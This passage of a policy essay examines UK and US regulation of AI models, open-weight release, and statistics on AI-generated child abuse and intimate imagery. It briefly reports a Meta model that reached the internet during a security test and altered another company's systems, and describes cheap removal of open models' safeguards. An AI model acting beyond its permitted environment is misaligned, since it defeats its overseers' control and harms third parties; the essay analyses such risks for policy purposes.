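The IWF welcomed the measure when the government announced it. The children's charity NSPCC also welcomed it but said that testing "cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). The charity wanted the law to require developers to use the new defence.

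Kidron's Amendment 209 to the bill would have required the provider of any online service, including a generative AI model, to assess how likely people were to use the service to create CSAM. A provider covered by the Online Safety Act would have had to tell Ofcom about any risk within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. Other providers would have reported to the National Crime Agency.

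The Lords debated the amendment on 2 March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) gives a transcript. Kidron called the testing defence "permission, not obligation". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported her, pointed out that the bill did nothing about general models that people could manipulate into producing CSAM. He wanted providers to test for this weakness before release. Another peer said that a legal duty would help parents who sued a company for damages.

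Hanson replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. He said the testing defence would already let companies find and fix weaknesses, and a separate government amendment would bring more chatbots under the existing duties on illegal content. He also thought police resources were better used to protect children and arrest offenders. In November, he had warned that an earlier version of the amendment would place "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency.

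This reply was weak on whether existing law covered the models Kidron had in mind. She said officials had told her that afternoon that the government's amendment covered only chatbots, and she offered to drop hers if anyone could show that the law dealt with generative models in some other way. Hanson did not give her that assurance. He may still have been right about the extra work for the agencies, since requiring any identified risk to be reported to Ofcom would probably produce a report about almost every capable image model.

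Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservative opposition, agreed with the aim but asked how the duty would work. Providers would assess themselves, and the amendment did not set a standard for the assessment or explain what would happen if a company did it badly. He also asked how companies of very different sizes could carry out the assessment consistently. Kidron answered that Parliament normally creates a power first and leaves the guidance to Ofcom and the government. That is true, and the government did the same with its testing defence, where nearly all the detail is still to come. But a duty would achieve little until his questions were answered, because a developer could run 50 easy prompts and declare the model safe.

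The amendment also suited hosted services better than open weights. Kidron wanted companies to reduce any risk they found within 14 days. xAI could have done this with Grok, but Black Forest Labs could not have done it for copies of FLUX.2 that people had already downloaded. It is also unclear whether a company that only publishes a file on someone else's site provides an online service. A duty meant for open models would have to apply to the developer and take effect before publication.

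Kidron said she would force a vote, though she expected to lose. The sections on CSAM generators in the final Act contain no duty to assess or test.

The government has since taken a similar position on advanced AI in general. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most of these models come from the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to them if it regulated alone.

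That argument is weaker for open image models. A foreign company can easily block British users from a hosted service, but it can't keep them from a file that anyone may copy. Britain would lose less access by requiring tests, but for the same reason the requirement would protect people less if foreign developers ignored it. The requirement would still apply to a developer based in Britain, such as Stability AI. The government would have to authorise somebody to test directly for CSAM before it could require such tests.

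## The United States in 2026: government review and the dispute over open weights

The United States also has no federal law requiring developers to test a model before release, but in 2026 the Trump administration began to review some of the most capable American models before the public could use them. It did so because language models had become very good at hacking. People who want to restrict open weights in general also worry mostly about hacking and biological weapons, so much of this dispute has little to do with image models.

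### How the review came about

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI safety, and his own administration promised light regulation. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and the White House began drafting its own order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409.

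Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". The ban had ended by August.

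OpenAI was next. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked for this limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to make the model available to everyone that day. The administration agreed to a broad launch by 8 July, according to a news report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

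### What the order provides

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process with four main steps.

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
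2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A high score makes a model "covered", which leads to early government access, but the order does not describe any result that should stop a release. The order also rules out reading this section as authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance. On paper, then, the government can delay a release only if the developer agrees.

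The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the process is voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its claim fairly well. OpenAI changed a launch at the government's request two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to switch off its best models. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also deciding which organisations could use new models early. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases.

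The limits of this power are unclear. The Commerce Department relied on export law, but a foreigner who types a question into a hosted model may not have received an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers.

### What nobody outside knows

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while smaller companies and open-source developers were largely absent from the previews. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the text, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories.

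The text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders could not establish, including which models the text covers, who has seen it, and whether a developer in the programme may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests American models.

The order itself has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new funding and that 30 days may be too short to find serious risks. Developers can also decline to take part, and a government store of details about unreleased models would attract spies.

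### Why open models are outside it

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Three people familiar with it said it would focus on the best products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. They had feared export controls on Chinese open models.

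MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, uses Meta as an example of what the exemption could mean. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. It would be odd if publishing the weights exempted that model from review, since Meta could not recall it afterward.

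One possible justification is that open models are less capable. AISI measured the difference in July 2026 by comparing the release dates of open and closed models that performed about equally well. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The Decoder reports that AISI also used simulated networks and estimated an overall gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The institute cautioned that the result did not predict how future open models would compare.

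In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. They reported that in September an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks on software. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. That is a little dramatic, since the five months from April to September fall within AISI's range, but five months is still a short lead. If the government thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to justify a new review in June, it is hard to see why an open model with similar abilities should need none in September.

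A better justification is that the review would not cover most of the models in question. According to Aspen Digital, six of the seven best open models in early July were Chinese, and a Chinese company is very unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. American officials could test such a model only after its release, when they could use the results to warn defenders but could not stop anyone from downloading it.

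The order's process would also need changes before it suited an American open model. Testers would have to fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. The stage with trusted partners could still be useful, because banks and power companies could spend some weeks using the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before its release.

### China's policy on open release

China's government has a policy of supporting open release. The House committees quote a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described the strategy as cheap exports that create lasting dependence. State investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. The committees want Americans to worry about this strategy, and they compare it to the spread of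 Huawei's network equipment, so their account is not neutral. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to publish weights, which is to win customers who would otherwise choose better-known American products.

China's open-weights policy may not last. The House committees note that some newer Chinese licences require big companies to negotiate their own deals with the developer. They also mention reports that China's government has considered limiting foreigners' access to its strongest models. Such limits would change the American debate considerably, because the usual objection to restricting open weights is that China will publish them anyway.

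So far, Washington has mostly tried to compete with Chinese open models and discourage their use. A bill that advanced in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The administration has considered making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, because new restrictions could anger industry or Beijing (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Federal investigators accuse several Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models and training on them. As of mid-October, the government had not put any of these developers on its trade blacklist over this (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

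### The case for restriction, and the replies

The Commerce Department's directive may have been clumsy, but it led to Anthropic's shutdown in June because one company controlled every copy. A similar order could not have shut down an open model, because publishing weights is irreversible and lets others keep their own copies.

The counterargument is that American restraint would not stop foreign releases. If the best open models are Chinese, Chinese companies largely determine when a given hacking ability becomes freely available, and a ban on American open weights would hardly change the date. A piece in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that such a ban would push the world towards Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that limiting access to closed models achieves much either.

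This reply is strong when applied to hacking in 2026, but it depends on which developers are ahead. If Chinese developers rely heavily on answers harvested from American models, as the House committees believe, better protection of the closed models could slow the open ones. The reply also works poorly for an ability that no open model has yet, because some developer would have to be the first to release it.

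The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. MacCarthy describes a test in which a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails for help making a dangerous virus, and the model answered. Opponents of review argue that there is little point in checking safeguards that anyone can remove.

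MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them through the developer's own service. They can, but the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and stop them. A better answer is that the reviewer should test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result then remains valid if someone later removes the safeguards, because the test measured what the model can do without them.

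Being able to remove a model's restrictions is also useful. In 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors, which it could do only because it had the weights. A dissident can run such a model on their own hardware, without sending questions to a company that might log them or over a network the state watches. Hosted models don't offer that security, and in June foreign users lost access to two of them overnight.

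The concern about catastrophic misuse is that one person with a capable model could do damage that used to require a team. According to public reports that the House committees cite, someone used a Chinese open-source attack tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The break-ins caused real harm, though far from a catastrophe, and they don't show that the attacker would have failed with an older model or a hosted one.

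Open models also help defend against hacking. A hospital or a volunteer software project can use one to look for flaws in its own code and then repair them. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Open models offer much less defensive benefit against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. The argument for restriction is therefore strongest where an ability helps attackers much more than defenders and no comparable open model exists.

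Restricting open weights has drawbacks even where the risk is real. Most universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to train a leading model, so without open weights they depend on whatever a few companies choose to sell them. Restrictions would also hinder research. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on pictures of a dog can restore its ability to generate guns after that ability has been erased, and Suriyakumar's team learned to recognise adapters made for abuse. Neither group could have done that work on Midjourney, because its weights are closed. A company could give selected researchers access, but it would then control who scrutinises its model.

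A secret veto over models judged too dangerous is easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets his own party use a new model before an election but not the opposition, or who holds up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. It also fears secret demands about a model's political opinions. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court after trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June shutdown an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact.

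Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and the Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. Both object mainly to such a power without published rules to govern it. This objection would be more serious for open-weight models, because their developers include universities and small firms that have less money than Anthropic to resist an unfair decision.

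### Tiered release and safe harbours

A government could make the manner of release depend on test results, instead of banning open weights or exempting them. Under tiered release, the developer would first remove the model's safeguards and fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible, then measure the danger against two fixed thresholds. If the result fell below the lower threshold, the developer could publish the weights. If it fell between the two, the developer could offer the model only as a hosted service or give the weights to approved researchers. If it exceeded the upper threshold, the developer would keep the weights private.

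Solaiman's levels of release describe these options, and tiering would turn them into rules. The middle tier makes most sense for hacking, where a few months of restricted use give defenders time to repair software. Reviewers would have to decide when to move a model to a less restrictive tier. If they do so whenever a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, the thresholds for open release will rise as competitors' models improve. Moonshot's promise to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models has the same weakness. If reviewers never loosen restrictions, they may hold back an American model long after everyone can download an equally dangerous Chinese one.

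A safe harbour relies on liability instead of requiring permission to publish. The law would protect a developer from certain lawsuits over what other people do with its model if the developer had run specified tests, kept the records and acted on the results. A developer that skipped the tests could still publish, but without the protection, and one that concealed a bad result would lose it. Britain's testing defence, by contrast, covers only the test itself.

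Small developers might like a safe harbour because they would know in advance what the law expects of them. But an easy test could protect careless companies and leave victims with nobody to sue. The list of tests would need regular updating, and somebody would have to check that a developer had tried hard to break its own model. A safe harbour would also do little about foreign developers that American courts cannot reach.

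### Export controls at chosen points

American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of some closed models' weights, but it excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. This leaves a strange incentive to publish, because a developer that sends its weights to one foreign customer may face more restrictions than one that releases them to everyone.

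Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right points. They are most effective when applied to the developer before publication. Afterwards, a government can act against the sites that host the model and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run it. MacCarthy would use both measures to enforce a ban on models that fail a review. He concedes that some criminals would still get copies, but thinks most companies and ordinary users would avoid a model they could find only on the dark web.

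How well this would work depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at half a byte per weight it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Few people have that much at home, so most users would have to rent it from a company that a government can regulate. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so regulating cloud companies would not be a useful way to control it. What happened with Civitai's deleted models also suggests that small files quickly reappear on other sites.

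American law cannot directly reach foreign hosts and clouds, whatever the size of the model. MacCarthy therefore proposes cooperation with China on a few narrow dangers. He argues that the United States would have more to bargain with if every model, open or closed, had to pass its review before entering the American market.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring permission before publication. If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them could be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled.

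The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it. In 2000, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

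Weights differ from source code because nobody wrote the 32 billion numbers in FLUX.2 [dev], and nobody can read them as a message. That makes them look more like a machine part than an essay. But researchers publish weights for some of the same reasons they publish data, so that others can check their results and build on them.

A court might well take a middle position. In 2001, a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Under that approach, the government would have to show that a rule serves an important purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A restriction on models that can build working cyberattacks might meet that test, but a ban on all open weights probably would not, since most open models pose little danger.

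Vagle argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. These could follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision about a Maryland law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly and, to block a film, must go to court and prove its case. For model weights, this could mean that a developer submits a model, the agency tests it against published criteria, and the developer may publish after 30 days unless the agency has asked a judge to stop it. The judge could examine classified evidence in private.

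The current American review has a 30-day limit but no published criteria and no role for judges. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review for any restriction on a model, including an open one, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn restrictions. These checks would make abuse harder but slow the government down, and a late court ruling would be little help if the developer was free to publish in the meantime.

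### What this means for image models

The American review does not cover ordinary image models. The order defines the models it covers by their "advanced cyber capabilities", which an ordinary image model lacks. Even the ability to help make biological weapons is outside the definition. An assistant that also generates images could qualify because of its hacking ability, but testers would have no reason to check how it edits photographs of real people. The xAI model behind the Grok scandal could have gone through the whole process without anyone checking whether it undressed people in images.

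Tiered release and safe harbours could both work for image models if the government chose different tests. The free-speech problem would be harder in one respect, because a rule about which pictures a model can make regulates content, and American courts examine such rules most strictly. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child, and Congress passed a narrower law the following year. Free-speech law does not protect obscene pictures or sexual abuse images of real children. A vetting law for image models would therefore be easiest to defend in court if it covered material that is already illegal and sexual images of real, identifiable people, and did not restrict images of invented adults.

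## What open image models have cost and what they have given

In 2022, a critic of Casper, Christoffersen and Yew asked how many people image models really harmed, and nobody had a good answer. Child-protection organisations have since published many figures on abuse involving AI, but the largest mostly counts something other than AI-generated pictures, and hardly any separate open-weight models from hosted ones.

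### The British count

The IWF counts abuse imagery that the public reports or its own analysts find. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The mix also shifted substantially from still images to video.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
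|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not in the published figures |

The 2024 figure for still images comes from subtracting the other numbers from the two-year total of 15,036 in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos multiplied. IWF analysts think offenders may have moved to video when several open video models came out that year, but the IWF has no figures on this.

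*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 40% more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. However, the 2025 count was low. The rate in early 2026 was almost three times the 2025 average, but only 1.8 times the 2024 average.

These numbers also depend on where analysts look. The 8,029 items in 2025 came from only 491 reports, so one large collection can change the total a lot. Analysts also have to recognise that a picture is AI-generated. Often they can do this only because they know the victim and can tell that the scene never happened, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). They may therefore miss convincing pictures of children they have never seen, and will probably miss more as generators improve.

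AI-generated pictures made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The IWF put 65% of AI-generated abuse videos in the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

### What 1.5 million American reports contain

NCMEC, the American reporting centre, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure.

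| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of its AI training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies reported in training data, other than Amazon's reports | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| Users putting a CSAM file through an AI tool without a prompt | 145,000 |
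| Other exploitation, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but not clear what | 133,000 |

About three quarters of the reports came from companies checking training data, and almost all of those came from Amazon. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn, who had earlier co-written a study of AI-generated CSAM, explains that the reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. Amazon ticked it for training pictures that matched hashes of known abuse images. None of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and many were false matches, because Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold. For months, journalists and politicians took the rise in reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse.

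The 2024 figure may have the same problem. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, other sources accounted for about 36,000 reports in 2024 and 330,000 in 2025, still a ninefold rise. These figures don't show how much of the rise came from more abuse and how much from more reporting.

The category of 145,000 is especially hard to interpret. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes it as users altering or manipulating CSAM, while the other page describes users who "engage or alter" a file, which could include someone who uploads an old abuse image to a chatbot and gets nothing back.

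Even without Amazon, the reports are poor evidence about open models. Companies submitted more than 99% of the reports NCMEC received on all subjects in 2025. They can report only what they see, which seldom includes images people make on their own computers. OpenAI, for example, filed about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. A hosted service that monitors its users well can therefore look worse in these statistics than an open model that nobody monitors.

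NCMEC's count of files is more direct. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. This count doesn't show which models made the files either.

### Which tools people use

*Video Deepfake Abuse* comes closest to measuring which models people choose. The researchers searched several websites for ten popular families of open-weight video models and counted the hits for each. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the hits on three pornographic Reddit forums, compared with 40% on three general forums. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of pornographic videos but also 91% of other videos, so it was the most popular model there for both.

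The study used pornography in general as a stand-in for NCII and compared open models only with each other. It is good evidence that a few developers' choices matter a great deal, but it can't show what share of abuse comes from open models rather than closed ones.

Other sources don't provide that share either. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (2025)* calls diffusion models the main tools for generating CSAM, but its examples of diffusion models include the hosted Midjourney and DALL-E as well as Stable Diffusion. The IWF's analysts say offenders began using the open video models of 2025 immediately. Many of these offenders are skilled and have powerful computers, and their methods can take months to learn.

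People with less technical skill use undressing apps. One analysis cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* found that 34 such services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. These apps make it harder to tell how much harm comes from open models and how much from closed ones, because the customer uses a hosted service while the operator may be running a modified open model.

Closed models from large companies have a mixed record. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII on a large scale. Someone used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of Taylor Swift, and the company quickly fixed the problem. Grok posted millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks. With Grok included, closed services might have produced more such images than open models in January 2026, depending on whether bikini pictures count.

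Open models, including those behind undressing apps, are probably the main source of photorealistic sexual deepfakes in ordinary months, but any percentage would be a guess. Police could help by recording which models they find on seized computers, and NCMEC could ask companies to name the model when they know it. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun a multi-year project to make its reporting system more precise.

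### What happens to victims

NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. NCMEC also describes offenders who, when a child refuses to send a nude picture, make one with AI and use it to blackmail the child. The threat can work even though the picture is fake, if the child fears what other people will think. Classmates also make such pictures, which then circulate at school.

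In Britain, under-18s can use Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports included images that the child believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). These figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. IWF analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained imagery that met the legal definition of CSAM. The NSPCC says that children who contact its helpline about such pictures are often frightened and ashamed.

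AI-generated images also harm people whose abuse was photographed years ago. The IWF found subscription sites where customers could generate new pictures from models based on known victims. A survivor who has spent years getting old images removed now faces new ones that can be produced without limit. Some offenders also claim that genuine recordings of abuse are AI-generated, which harms other victims.

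These accounts show that the harm is serious, but not how common or lasting it is. Helplines hear only from children who ask for help, and many people never learn that a deepfake of them exists. The IWF also says that AI-generated CSAM makes viewers more likely to abuse children in person, but this is harder to show because people who look for such material may already have been more likely to abuse children.

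### What open weights made possible

Open image models have also been useful to many people. In his 2023 *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Stability AI's Ben Brooks said that developers had downloaded the company's models more than 100 million times and that up to 80% of all AI-generated images were made with Stable Diffusion models. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters in 2024.

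These are companies' figures about their own success, and they measure activity rather than value. One person can download a model many times, and the 100 million includes language and audio models. Estimating the value of open image models would require knowing what users would have done without them. An illustrator who would otherwise have paid for Midjourney saved the price of a subscription and gained some extra control. The gain was much larger for an illustrator who needed a model of her own drawing style and didn't want to upload her drawings to a company.

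The 80% figure also complicates the argument about harm. If it was even roughly right, abusers with no particular preference for Stable Diffusion would still mostly have used it, so a large share of abusive images would mainly reflect its popularity. Even so, better safeguards on such a popular model could have prevented some of the abuse.

The benefits to science are easier to identify, though not all of the research needed public weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argues that weights are essential for several kinds of safety and security research. It adds that companies often retire hosted models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments. Some questions need the training data and not just the weights, and Thiel's audit of LAION-5B used no model weights.

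| Research | What it needs | Could a service have provided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering near copies of training pictures | Very many outputs, and training data to compare them with | Largely, if the developer shared the data |
| Measuring bias in pictures of people | Many outputs; also the training data, to find causes | Largely |
| Testing concept erasure | Permission to change the weights and retrain | Only with deep access to the developer's servers |
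| Screening adapters | The model's internal activations, and many adapters | In part |

Adapter screening is hard to count as a benefit of open models. Suriyakumar's team needed open weights to develop Gaussian probing, but hosts need the method mainly because people can make adapters for open models and share them freely. Much of the need for screening would not exist if Stable Diffusion and FLUX had stayed on their developers' servers.

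### Structured access

The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for an alternative to publishing a model. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use or study the model through an interface that limits what they can do and prevents them from removing the limits. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also considers other ways to achieve the aims of open release.

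Access could vary by user. Members of the public might only be able to send prompts, while approved researchers could also read the model's internal activations, request millions of pictures without the usual filters, or fine-tune a copy kept on the developer's servers. Li and colleagues could have run their dog-picture experiment on such a service, but it would have been slower, and the developer would have known the result before anyone else.

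With structured access, unlike Stability AI's researcher-only stage in 2022, researchers never receive a file that they could leak.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards (2024)* describes controlled access as a stage before open release, after which the developer publishes the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. For an image model, little misuse during hosted access would be weak evidence that the model is safe to release, because abusers who expect the weights to follow can wait for them.

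If structured access replaced open weights, a company could turn away a critic or withdraw access after an embarrassing paper. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, but someone would have to pay for the computers and staff. Structured access also wouldn't help a hospital that can't send its images to an outside company, or an artist who wants a model that will still work in ten years.

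### Six steps, applied to intimate images

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, which is the harm beyond what would have happened anyway. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. They also applied the framework to NCII. Later evidence fills some of the gaps.

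1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the abuser, the method and the resources needed. For NCII, these are mostly individuals or online groups who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures. A teenager with one photograph of a classmate and a hobbyist who trains adapters are different threats, but most statistics combine them.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before 2022, and users of one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. There is no estimate of how much NCII people would be making today if nobody had released an open image model.
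3. **Establish the existing defences.** Platforms can remove images, and the non-profit StopNCII coordinates removal across several of them. For imagery of children, content came down an average of 2.6 days after NCMEC notified the host in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A comparable figure for adults would help, as would the share of images that nobody ever reports.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Open models let people without editing skills produce images of a particular person, and the tens of thousands of adapters on Civitai that depicted celebrities show how widely people used this ability. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. Its size depends on the comparison. It looks large beside DALL-E 2, but much smaller beside Grok in early January 2026.
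5. **Judge how easy new defences would be.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. They considered it feasible to act against models made specifically for NCII. Civitai's deletions since then support this only in part, because users uploaded thousands of the deleted models again elsewhere.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Old models remain available however well developers guard new ones, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms. An analyst should also say how much better new models must be before abusers switch to them, which nobody has measured.

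The fourth step has the largest gap. To fill it, researchers would need to know which models were used to make a representative sample of NCII, and what the people who made it would have used otherwise. An easier test would be to check whether abuse communities switch tools after a better-protected model comes out. If they keep using an older model, the new release probably added little to the abuse.

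The framework's inventors acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and that it can't assess dangers nobody has thought of. Its results also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because they knew of no successful misuse of open models. By 2026, open models had become far better at hacking.

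Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think the risk from open image models justifies restricting their release. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, they argue that image generators are so cheap to train that governments could never police everyone able to make one. They would rather act against misuse, especially on the platforms that distribute non-consensual intimate images.

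The figures in *Video Deepfake Abuse* weaken this argument. Many people could train a video generator, but abusers mostly used a few models from well-known companies. If those companies had protected their models better, some abusers would have switched to worse ones, and the poorer results and extra effort would have put some of them off. That supports asking the leading developers to test and filter, but not requiring a licence for every hobbyist.

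### When every release looks small

Marginal risk also has the problem that came up with gpt-oss, which is that small increases add up when each developer compares its model with those already available. If $R_k$ is the total risk after release number $k$, the marginal risk of that release is $R_k - R_{k-1}$. Over $n$ releases, these add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_n - R_0$$

Limiting the risk that each release adds therefore doesn't limit the total risk. If ten releases each make abuse 5% more common, abuse rises by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully say that it added little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to judging an open release against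 earlier open releases, because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

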